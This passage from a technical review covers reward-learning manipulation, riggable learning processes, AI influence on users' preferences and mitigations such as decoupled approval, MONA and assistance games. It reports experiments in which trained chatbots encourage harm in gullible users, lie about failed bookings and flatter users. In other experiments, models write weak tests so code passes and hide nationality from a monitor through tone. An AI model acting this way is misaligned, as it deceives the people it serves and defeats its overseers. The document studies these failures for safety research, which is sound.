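is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

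A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only discovers facts about the environment. There must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but $\mu$ alone determines how likely each reward function is to be correct.

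Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect new evidence to shift its beliefs about the environment in any particular direction. Everitt and Hutter made the same true of beliefs about values by forbidding some actions, whereas Armstrong and colleagues ask whether the learning process already has this property.

### A child asks a parent

In the paper's main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. The child's only action is to ask one parent, and the child treats the answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 after learning that banking is right but only 1 after learning that medicine is right, because banking is the easier career to do well in. The learning process stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

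| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | riggable |

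If the parents agree, the answer is fixed before the child asks, and either parent will give it. The child therefore expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 whichever parent it asks.

If the parents answer independently, the child still expects 5.5 from either question. But no rule $\eta$ can assign a right career to the world where the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Hearing "banker" from the mother makes the child certain that banking is right, and hearing "doctor" from the father makes the child certain that medicine is. This world is still possible after either answer, so $\eta$ would have to make both careers the single right one in it, which is impossible.

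A child who asks a parent which career to pursue learns nothing if the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. By choosing to ask the mother, the child chooses banking.

### Paying for the convenient answer

Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because doing so gives a reward of 9 instead of 1. A penalty of 5, which is not in their paper, shows the waste more clearly.

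| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if banking is right whatever the parents say | 5 | **10** |
| Reward if medicine is right whatever the parents say | −4 | **1** |
| Reward the child expects | **5** (it learns "banker") | 1 (it learns "doctor") |

Under either fixed reward function, asking the father is better by 5 points. The child still asks the mother, because the two questions lead to different reward functions and it would score 5 under hers but only 1 under the father's. It would ask her at any penalty below 9.

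Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. The agent follows one policy even though another is sure to do better by every reward function it might learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, but that every riggable process would make the agent do it if the reward functions were reassigned in some way and the rest of the process stayed the same. A riggable process might therefore work well with the reward functions its designers tested and fail badly with others.

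A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gave a more disturbing example. An agent can ask a person whether they want to try heroin, or administer it without asking. If it administers the drug, it sees a look of ecstasy and learns a reward function that gives 5 for administering and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns one that gives −1 for administering and 1 for asking. Asking scores higher under both functions. But the agent scores each action by the function it would learn after taking it, so it expects 5 from administering and 1 from asking, and it administers the heroin.

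People do something similar. In an example by Rohin Shah in the Alignment Newsletter, a student, Sandra, has to ask her teacher when a project is due. She should start today whatever the deadline is. But if the teacher is suggestible, she may instead spend today persuading the teacher to make it later.

### Reversing what the agent learns

Unriggability does not rule out all manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. It will then be rewarded if its opponent wins.

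With or without the swap, the agent has an even chance of getting the reward function that favours white. It can't change that chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent gets its reward by losing. It makes the swap because it can lose almost any game on purpose, whereas it would win only about half its games against an equal opponent, leaving draws aside.

The definition constrains only the average reward function, and the agent has changed which reward function goes with which situation. Sandra could do the same by getting early deadlines for her easy projects and late ones for her hard projects, while keeping the number of early and late deadlines the same.

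Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties are nevertheless closely related. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments, each of which fixes what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions, is always large enough. A large enough set may have to include environments that could not really exist.

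The paper gives the following equivalent for parents who answer independently. $R_B$ is the reward function for banking, $R_D$ is the reward function for medicine, and the last column uses their values, 10 and 1.

| World | Right reward function | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both would say banker | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ | 14.5 |
| They would disagree | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | 5.5 |
| Both would say doctor | $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ | −3.5 |

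If a child hears "banker" from either parent, the parents are equally likely to agree on banking or to disagree. The expected reward is therefore the average of 14.5 and 5.5, which is 10, as before. After "doctor", it is the average of 5.5 and −3.5, which is 1. The averages are correct, but nobody would have chosen these reward functions, because the child now loses reward for succeeding in medicine when both parents favour banking.

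Because the averages match, every policy has the same value under both processes, so the agent behaves the same way under both. The chess agent's process is unriggable, so there is an uninfluenceable process, with similarly odd mixtures as its reward functions, that makes the swap just as attractive. Shah suspected that Sandra's trick with the easy and hard projects might also count as uninfluenceable, depending on the exact formalisation. A designer who has shown that a process is uninfluenceable still needs to check what its reward functions are.

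Armstrong's later essay *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an equivalent example that is easier to picture. A ghost with its own opinion about the right career possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. The child gets each answer as often as it would from two independent parents, but now the ghost's opinion determines the answer whichever parent the child asks.

The two stories differ once the child learns something new. Suppose it finds the father's diary, which lowers the chance that he will say "banker" to 20%. The mother's chance is still 50%, so the child can improve its odds of becoming a banker by asking her, and the process is now riggable. If it had found the ghost's diary instead, the chance would have changed equally for both parents. Armstrong concludes that a process which is unriggable but influenceable depends on a coincidence, which extra information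 will usually destroy.

### The path from action to value

A causal diagram makes the difference easier to see. In the riggable career example, the child's action affects its reward along this path:

$$\text{action} \to \text{answer} \to \text{learned reward function} \to \text{final reward}$$

In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function comes from the environment instead:

$$\text{environment} \to \text{reward function} \to \text{final reward} \leftarrow \text{history} \leftarrow \text{action}$$

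The action still affects the final reward, as it must for the agent to achieve anything, but no longer by changing the reward function. The agent's beliefs about the reward function still depend on what it has observed.

Adding one ability can let an agent steer what it learns. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that runs a forum with a secret section. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it tests by checking whether they know a password. Asking users to type the password and checking what they type do not affect who knows it. But if the bot can also send users messages, it can send them the password, and Armstrong and colleagues note that it then has a reason to do so while nominally asking for it.

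Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used similar diagrams in their 2019 paper on tampering with sensors and code. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* explains that they divided each observation into data, which gives the agent evidence about the reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. To the agent, the user's true reward function is then another unknown part of the environment. Rigging requires a path in the diagram from the agent's actions to the data.

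Replying to Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials, where a treatment can have no effect on average and still affect individual patients. He guessed that unriggable means no average effect, and uninfluenceable means no effect in any individual case. The career example fits this. If the parents answer independently, there are four possible worlds. Asking the mother rather than the father changes the child's career from doctor to banker in one world and from banker to doctor in another, so the average effect is zero. If the parents agree, which parent is asked makes no difference in any world.

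### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that a person will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the note itself, so this process is highly riggable. Now suppose the agent must instead maximise the reward function that the person *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written.

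To apply this in general, designers choose a default policy $\pi$, such as asking the mother. The right reward function in each environment is then whatever the original process would have learned there if the agent had followed $\pi$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The agent only has to work out what following $\pi$ would have shown, without actually following it, and nothing the agent does can change what $\pi$ would have shown.

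The researchers compared this *counterfactual* agent with a standard one on a 4-by-3 grid. Money lies one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Taking the money earns 10 if banking is the right career, taking the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is, and each step subtracts 0.1. A standard agent that asks neither parent keeps equal weight on the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so the career she would name counts as the right one.

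Both agents learned by Q-learning, which uses trial and error to estimate the return from each action in each state. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up. They took the mother's answer as correct. The table gives the rewards of the policies the agents learned.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
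|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks to her anyway because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

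The standard agent's refusal to ask when both parents would say "doctor" is more worrying. It knows what they would answer, but until it asks, half of its reward function still favours banking, and half of banking's reward of 10 is more than the reward of 1 it would get for "doctor" after asking. An agent like this would appear uncertain about what people want but would never check.

When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. Its score is low, at 2.45, because the researchers treat the mother's answer as correct. If they had treated the father's answer as correct, the agent's behaviour would have been ideal. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent's failure doesn't depend on which parent is treated as correct, because the agent goes against both.

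The experiment shows that ordinary trial and error can find these strategies when they increase reward, though the world is tiny, with 36 combinations of location and belief. The researchers gave the counterfactual agent the correct probabilities for each parent's answers, so the experiment does not show how well an agent could predict what a real person would have said.

### Who supplies the link from facts to values

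An uninfluenceable process needs the rule $\eta$, which specifies what people's values are in each possible world. Armstrong argues that no amount of observation can supply this rule. If a man orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, recommends it to friends and goes back for more, that is evidence that he likes it. The evidence is much weaker if he owes money to the restaurant's owner, who is a mobster. Designers have to provide the assumptions about how an AI should interpret such cases, which Armstrong calls *bridging assumptions* in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*.

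The definition of an uninfluenceable process puts almost no restriction on the values that process provides. A process that finds out what the mother thinks and then does the opposite is just as uninfluenceable as one that obeys her, and so is one that never learns at all. *Learning and manipulating learning* makes a similar point with the old puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI that asks a guard at random and believes the answer is learning a real fact about the world, though perhaps the wrong one. An AI that commits to an answer only after working out which guard is honest seems more careful, but it can rig the result. If it expects an inconvenient answer, it can stop investigating just before it becomes sure who is honest.

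Shah instead attributes the problem to training that improves the part of the system that acts but doesn't change the rule that updates its beliefs, so the actor learns to manipulate the rule's output. In his example, Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot's designers have told it to infer that she prefers whichever fruit she eats. The robot finds apples easier to grasp, so it throws away the bananas, and when Alice eats an apple, it infers that she prefers apples. The inference is correct, but the robot would have made it even if she preferred bananas. Shah favours assistance games, in which the agent maximises expected reward under its prior and so gains nothing by misleading itself.

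Armstrong replied that an agent can reach the same bad result without tricking any part of itself. Suppose it knows that a person will normally refuse heroin if asked, but will normally want more once given it. If the agent also assumes that people know their own reward function and are trying to communicate it, it needs a reward function that explains both facts. One such function makes heroin good for people who were forced to take it before anyone asked them. The best policy under that function is to force heroin on the person. Shah agreed that updating on the assumption that people are rational would probably be unsafe. He claimed only that an agent with an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig its learning relative to the prior it started with. The two positions are consistent, and together they imply that avoiding the bad result depends mostly on the prior and the update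 rule.

Koen Holtman, who has written about similar causal models, criticised the theory in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. He likes the attempt to define safety properties mathematically, but thinks this route is most likely a dead end. His counterexample is a learning process that always settles on the same reward function, which is how much the agent's human teacher smiles. No action changes what the agent learns, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling.

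Armstrong and colleagues made claims only about whether the learning process is bad, not whether the reward function is, so Holtman's example doesn't contradict their theorems. But it shows that the word "uninfluenceable" is too broad for what they defined, since the property protects the choice of reward function but not the people whose reactions the function measures. Holtman proposes adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

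He also worries about an agent whose prior rules out influencing its teacher when it plainly can. Such an agent would have to believe strange things about the world, and might therefore act unsafely or very inefficiently. He tried to construct a small, clear example of this but did not find one, so it remains a conjecture.

### Shutting out legitimate changes of mind

Blocking every path from the agent's actions to the learned values would also block paths that people want open. For example, the robot might tell its owner that the window above the desk leaks, and the owner might then decide to have the papers put away. This would change what the robot learns about the owner's wishes, just as asking during the phone call did. The causal diagram is the same in both cases, even though the robot helps the owner decide in one and takes advantage of a distraction in the other.

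Armstrong gives the example of a person who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries, and an AI that knows strawberries would become their favourite food after a few tries. Most people would accept the AI mildly persuading this person to try strawberries, but not heroin. Nor would they accept an AI that prevented all such changes by never letting anyone learn how tastes develop. For a very capable AI, there may be little practical difference between persuading someone and forcing them, because it can predict the result of either. Only a judgement about which influences are legitimate separates these cases, and designers have to build that judgement into the bridging assumptions.

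The counterfactual method has the same difficulty. It defines the right reward function as what the owner would have said had nobody switched the robot on, so it ignores anything the owner learns from living with the robot. Designers could choose a different default policy, such as one that explains the relevant facts and then asks. The agent would then aim at what an informed owner would have said, which would let some legitimate teaching count. But the designers would have to decide in advance which facts are relevant and how to present them fairly. They would also have to define "asking" and "owner" in terms the agent can apply to the world, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge is itself a hard problem.

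People have to make corrections while the agent is running, often for reasons nobody foresaw. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. As a compromise, they suggest looking for an "almost unriggable" process that is easier to specify and change, but they do not offer one.

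## Influence on human feedback, measured and reduced

Suppose the tidying robot files its owner's papers every evening. The owner minds at first, but after a month they have come to like an empty desk. The robot's behaviour caused this preference, but the preference is real, and the robot has not misread the owner or corrupted any feedback. Learning from such an owner is riggable, because the result depends on what the robot does.

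Most value learning methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption and ask what an AI system should then optimise.

### Which self should judge

Their model splits each situation into the state of the outside world, $s$, and the person's *cognitive state*, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both:

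$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can rate any action, including one the system takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. Designers therefore have to decide which state's ratings to use.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave them out. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist when he sees one and reverts after a step without any. The original Bob rates a step without theories at 10 and a step with them at −100. The converted Bob rates a step without theories at −100 and a step with them at 100. The table adds up the ratings over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

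| Whose ratings count | Never show theories | Always show theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | **30** | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = **100** |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | **300** |

If Bob as he was at the start does the judging, the system leaves him alone. If Bob as he is now judges each step, the system converts him, because two good ratings outweigh the bad one. Over only two steps, converting him would score 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone.

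Most people would side with the starting Bob. But Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers also describe a case where an AI fitness trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. She hates the nudges while she is tired but is glad of them once she has energy. Many people would side with her later self, so the numbers alone can't determine which self should judge.

Serving a person's starting preferences has other drawbacks. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his starting preferences pushes him to become a poet and to remain one.

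Scoring each step by the person's values at that step can even lead to influence that every self opposes. Suppose the person's initial self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self that results from influence rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Yet influencing the person at the first step and doing nothing at the second earns more (0 + 25 = 25) than doing nothing twice (5 + 5 = 10), because the influenced self rates both options higher.

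Developers often choose which self to follow without noticing. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time roughly follows the current self, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers comes closer to following the later self. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time can amount to following the starting self. These matches hold only under simplifying assumptions.

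Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as an inactive system. This protects Bob but also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

### Influence with and without a plan

Before showing Bob anything, a planner could calculate that changing his mind would lead to higher total ratings. Its world model would predict the change, and its value model would add up the later ratings, giving that plan 100 against 30 for the alternative. Engineers who inspected the chosen plan might find the predicted change in Bob. A reward-seeking policy might make a similar calculation inside its network, where it would be harder to find.

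A training process can produce the same behaviour without any plan. Suppose a recommender chooses three videos per session. It records whether a user currently likes conspiracy videos, predicts the total rating for the rest of the session after each possible choice, and picks the choice with the higher prediction. Its developers retrain the predictor on each round of data.

1. In the first round, the recommender chooses at random. For users like the original Bob, sessions that open with a conspiracy video average −122.5, and sessions that open with an ordinary one average −57.5. After retraining, it shows these users ordinary videos. It shows conspiracy videos to users who already like them.
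2. In the second round, it still opens a few sessions with a conspiracy video as an experiment. Those users convert, the recommender goes on giving them what they now like, and their sessions total 100. The other sessions total 30.
3. After the next retraining, it opens with conspiracy videos for everyone.

The recommender only picked the option with the best record. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system on a long-term measure leads to the same policy as full reinforcement learning on that measure, if the predictions are accurate enough. In 2016, YouTube's recommender was choosing videos one at a time based on the watch time of the whole session. It is unclear whether real recommenders reach the policy the theory predicts, because their predictions are imperfect, their users keep changing for reasons other than the recommendations, and developers filter and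 reorder the results.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that simulations have shown recommender systems can have an incentive to influence users harmfully. Their own experiments tested for the same incentive in chatbots.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot with safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, before the next round. They used four settings with 128,000 different opening situations.

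| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user in therapy is tempted to do something harmful | encouragement | to encourage drug use, violence or theft | 1 |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | no mention of the error | to claim success, or cast doubt on the trip | 2 |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | a user who tries it and enjoys it | to leave out the risks | 2 |
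| A user asks a political question | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views | 1 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot showed little of it except in the third setting. Selection for good ratings was enough to produce it. The method found new behaviour only by sampling replies at random, and two of the settings ended after one reply, so in those two the chatbot had no later turn to benefit from changing the user.

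Most of this evidence shows chatbots pleasing people who already want something harmful, not changing what people want. The smoking setting comes closest to Bob's case. There, the chatbot greatly increased how often users took the harmful action, and users later rated it higher because they had a good experience. But the researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

In the therapy setting, they also tested what happens when most users reward good advice. They made only a small share of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the rest properly. When the researchers wrote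 two situations that differed only in the user's character, the trained model treated the two users differently. The targeting also emerged when the gameable users' backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

Targeting made the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. Adding general safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder for a filter to recognise.

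The model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it was planning. When Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. It had not produced such reasoning during training. The researchers suspect that training had distorted the reasoning to fit whatever behaviour earned good ratings.

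Similar harm emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The main weakness is that no real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable. They point to a separate study in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions. That study makes the general effect more credible, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

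### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

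Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The trial with users could not have been an independent check on the training signal, because it also measured thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. The episode is limited evidence about the effect of ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes without saying how much each contributed. Its account also does not show that the model changed what users wanted.

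OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with influence that users come to regret. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but makes users trust the recommender less, so a system that optimises over a longer horizon avoids it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. However, converting Bob increases total reward only over three steps or more, so a longer horizon can remove one kind of harmful influence and introduce another.

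### Rating actions that the system did not take

*Decoupled approval* separates the action a system takes from the action a person rates. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the policy chooses two actions independently. The system carries out the first and asks a person to rate the second, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose a chatbot can give a plain answer, which its user thinks deserves a 5, or a flattering one, which deserves a 3. Flattery also puts the user in a good mood, which adds 4 to the next rating, whichever answer is being rated. In ordinary training, the flattering answer gets 7 and the plain one gets 5, so training favours flattery. With decoupled approval, the good mood is equally likely to affect the rating of either answer. If the chatbot flatters half the time, the plain answer averages 7 and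 the flattering one 5, so training favours the plain answer.

In general, let $k$ be the action the person rates, $\delta(s,k)$ their honest approval and $c$ the amount that the system's other action adds to the rating. The average policy gradient update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

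where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's weights. The last factor is always zero, so the distortion disappears on average. The person doesn't have to notice it. In a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering, Uesato and colleagues found that ordinary agents tampered with their feedback, while agents trained with decoupled approval did not and still did their tasks well.

The proof assumes that the influence shifts every rating by the same amount. Bob's conversion instead raises his rating of conspiracy theories and lowers his rating of everything else. Suppose he starts each round unconverted, and the system shows him theories half the time before asking him to rate an independently chosen option. His ratings then average 0 for showing theories and −45 for leaving them out, so training favours theories. It would favour leaving them out only if the system began by showing them less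 than about 35% of the time. Decoupling still helps a little, because ordinary training on ratings Bob gives after the system has acted would favour theories however often the system showed them at first.

The method also needs people who can foresee an action's consequences well enough to rate it accurately.

### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

Another approach is to stop counting any benefit that the system gets by changing the person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes that designers mark part of the environment, such as a user's preferences, as a "delicate state". An ordinary objective scores an action $a$ together with the preferences $\theta_a$ that result from it. A path-specific objective instead uses the preferences $\theta_{\bar a}$ that would have resulted from a baseline action $\bar a$, such as doing nothing:

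$$U(a, \theta_a) \quad\text{becomes}\quad U(a, \theta_{\bar a})$$

If the system does nothing, Bob stays unconverted, so his original ratings apply at every step and showing him theories scores −300 instead of 100. The idea resembles Armstrong's counterfactual agent, which used the answer a parent would have given under a default policy.

The system then has no reason to change Bob deliberately or to avoid changing him by accident. If the original Bob clicks on alarming news, the system will show him alarming news, even if this gradually makes him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues note that the approach relies on such side effects being fairly harmless, and that the simulated recommender in the original work suggests they often are not. The approach also doesn't help the reluctant poet, because the system did nothing to create his ambition.

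Like Armstrong's method, it gives the system no credit for good influence either. Designers must also separate a person's preferences from the rest of the world and predict how those preferences would have developed without the system, which is hard when the person uses it every day.

### Approving one step at a time

In *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), training rewards each step without counting anything that happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the usual sum of present and future rewards with

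$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer must judge without seeing what the step led to. The system can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see their value in advance. This is a form of the short-sighted training that Google DeepMind considered more promising than quantilisation.

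Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and they scored the program on those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests that a bad program could pass. Programs from the MONA-trained model scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones. Each method had ten training runs.

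In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor hardly ever objected. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model's performance did not change, and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

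The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and so collected the reward twice, whereas the MONA agent pushed in one box and finished.

These results concern a system that sets up its own later reward, as the recommender does when it converts Bob. But none of the experiments involved changing a person, and MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to influence the feedback. A flattering reply can win approval immediately, and the therapy chatbot did all its damage in one turn. The system also still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer.

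The approval must not depend on results, either. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The summariser soon learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the hidden bias returned.

A system trained with MONA also misses good strategies that an overseer would not recognise, such as the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's 2016 games against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch those systems' reward hacking by monitoring.

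### Learning in separate batches

Developers can also collect a batch of feedback, train on it, and leave the deployed policy unchanged until the next batch. The policy cannot alter the ratings in a fixed batch while it trains on them. But the people who supply the next batch will have been using the new policy in the meantime, so it could still influence their ratings.

The recommender that converted Bob and the chatbots of Williams and colleagues both learned in batches. The chatbots had new users in each round, so the harm emerged even without anyone's preferences carrying over between batches. Real users' preferences would carry over. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically retraining the reward model may not undo a harmful change, because Bob, once converted, would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. Developers could keep using only the first batch of feedback, but the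 system would then keep serving the preferences users had when they gave it, even if some have since changed their minds for good reasons.

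## Assistance: acting for a person whose goals are uncertain

Developers who train in batches first learn what people want, then train a policy on the result. An assistance game combines these steps. The assistant starts without knowing the person's goal but is scored by that goal from the first step, so it has a reason to learn about the goal whenever knowing more would help the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal definition of aligning a machine's values with a person's.

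### One reward that only the person knows

The game has a person $H$, an assistant $R$ and a goal $\theta$, which chance picks at the start from a known probability distribution. Only the person sees $\theta$. At each step both of them act and both receive the same reward, and together they try to maximise

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

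The person chooses actions knowing the situation $s$ and the goal $\theta$. The assistant knows only the situation and what both of them have done so far. For any fixed way the person might behave, finding the best assistant is a planning problem with one hidden variable, the goal.

In an assistance game, the reward depends on $\theta$ itself and not on what the person says about it, so approval won by fooling the person adds nothing to the reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, see this as an advantage over RLHF, where a chatbot can score well by fooling the person who rates it.

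*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others, contrasts the game with learning a reward function first and optimising it afterwards. One difference is which questions a robot asks. Suppose the tidying robot is unsure about two things. The papers on the desk are probably rubbish, but the robot would lose 20 points for throwing away any the owner needs. The owner may want the books arranged by colour or by author, but the choice hardly matters. Each question subtracts 1 point because it tries the owner's patience.

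| | Papers on the desk | Order of the books |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot believes | 90% likely to be rubbish | 50% colour, 50% author |
| Uncertainty | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Points for getting it right | 3 for binning rubbish | 0.5 |
| Best result without asking | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7 | **0.25** |
| Result of asking | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = **1.7** | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

An assistant asks about the papers and guesses about the books, whereas a system that tries to learn as much as possible about the owner's values would ask about the books, because it is more uncertain about them. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites the same advantage for its method, which learns about a person while advising them and so reduces its uncertainty where that affects a decision. Designers can give a reward learner a rule for choosing useful questions, but in an assistance game the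 rule follows from the objective.

If the owner is out for the afternoon, a robot that has finished learning would bin the papers, because binning them is worth 0.7 and leaving them is worth 0. An assistant also takes into account what it will find out later. It can put the papers in a box, which subtracts 0.2 for effort, and bin them in the evening if they turn out to be rubbish. That plan is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

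If the owner takes a sheet from the box in the evening and starts writing on it, the robot may not need to ask, because this is strong evidence that the papers matter. A system with a separate learning phase would have stopped learning by then.

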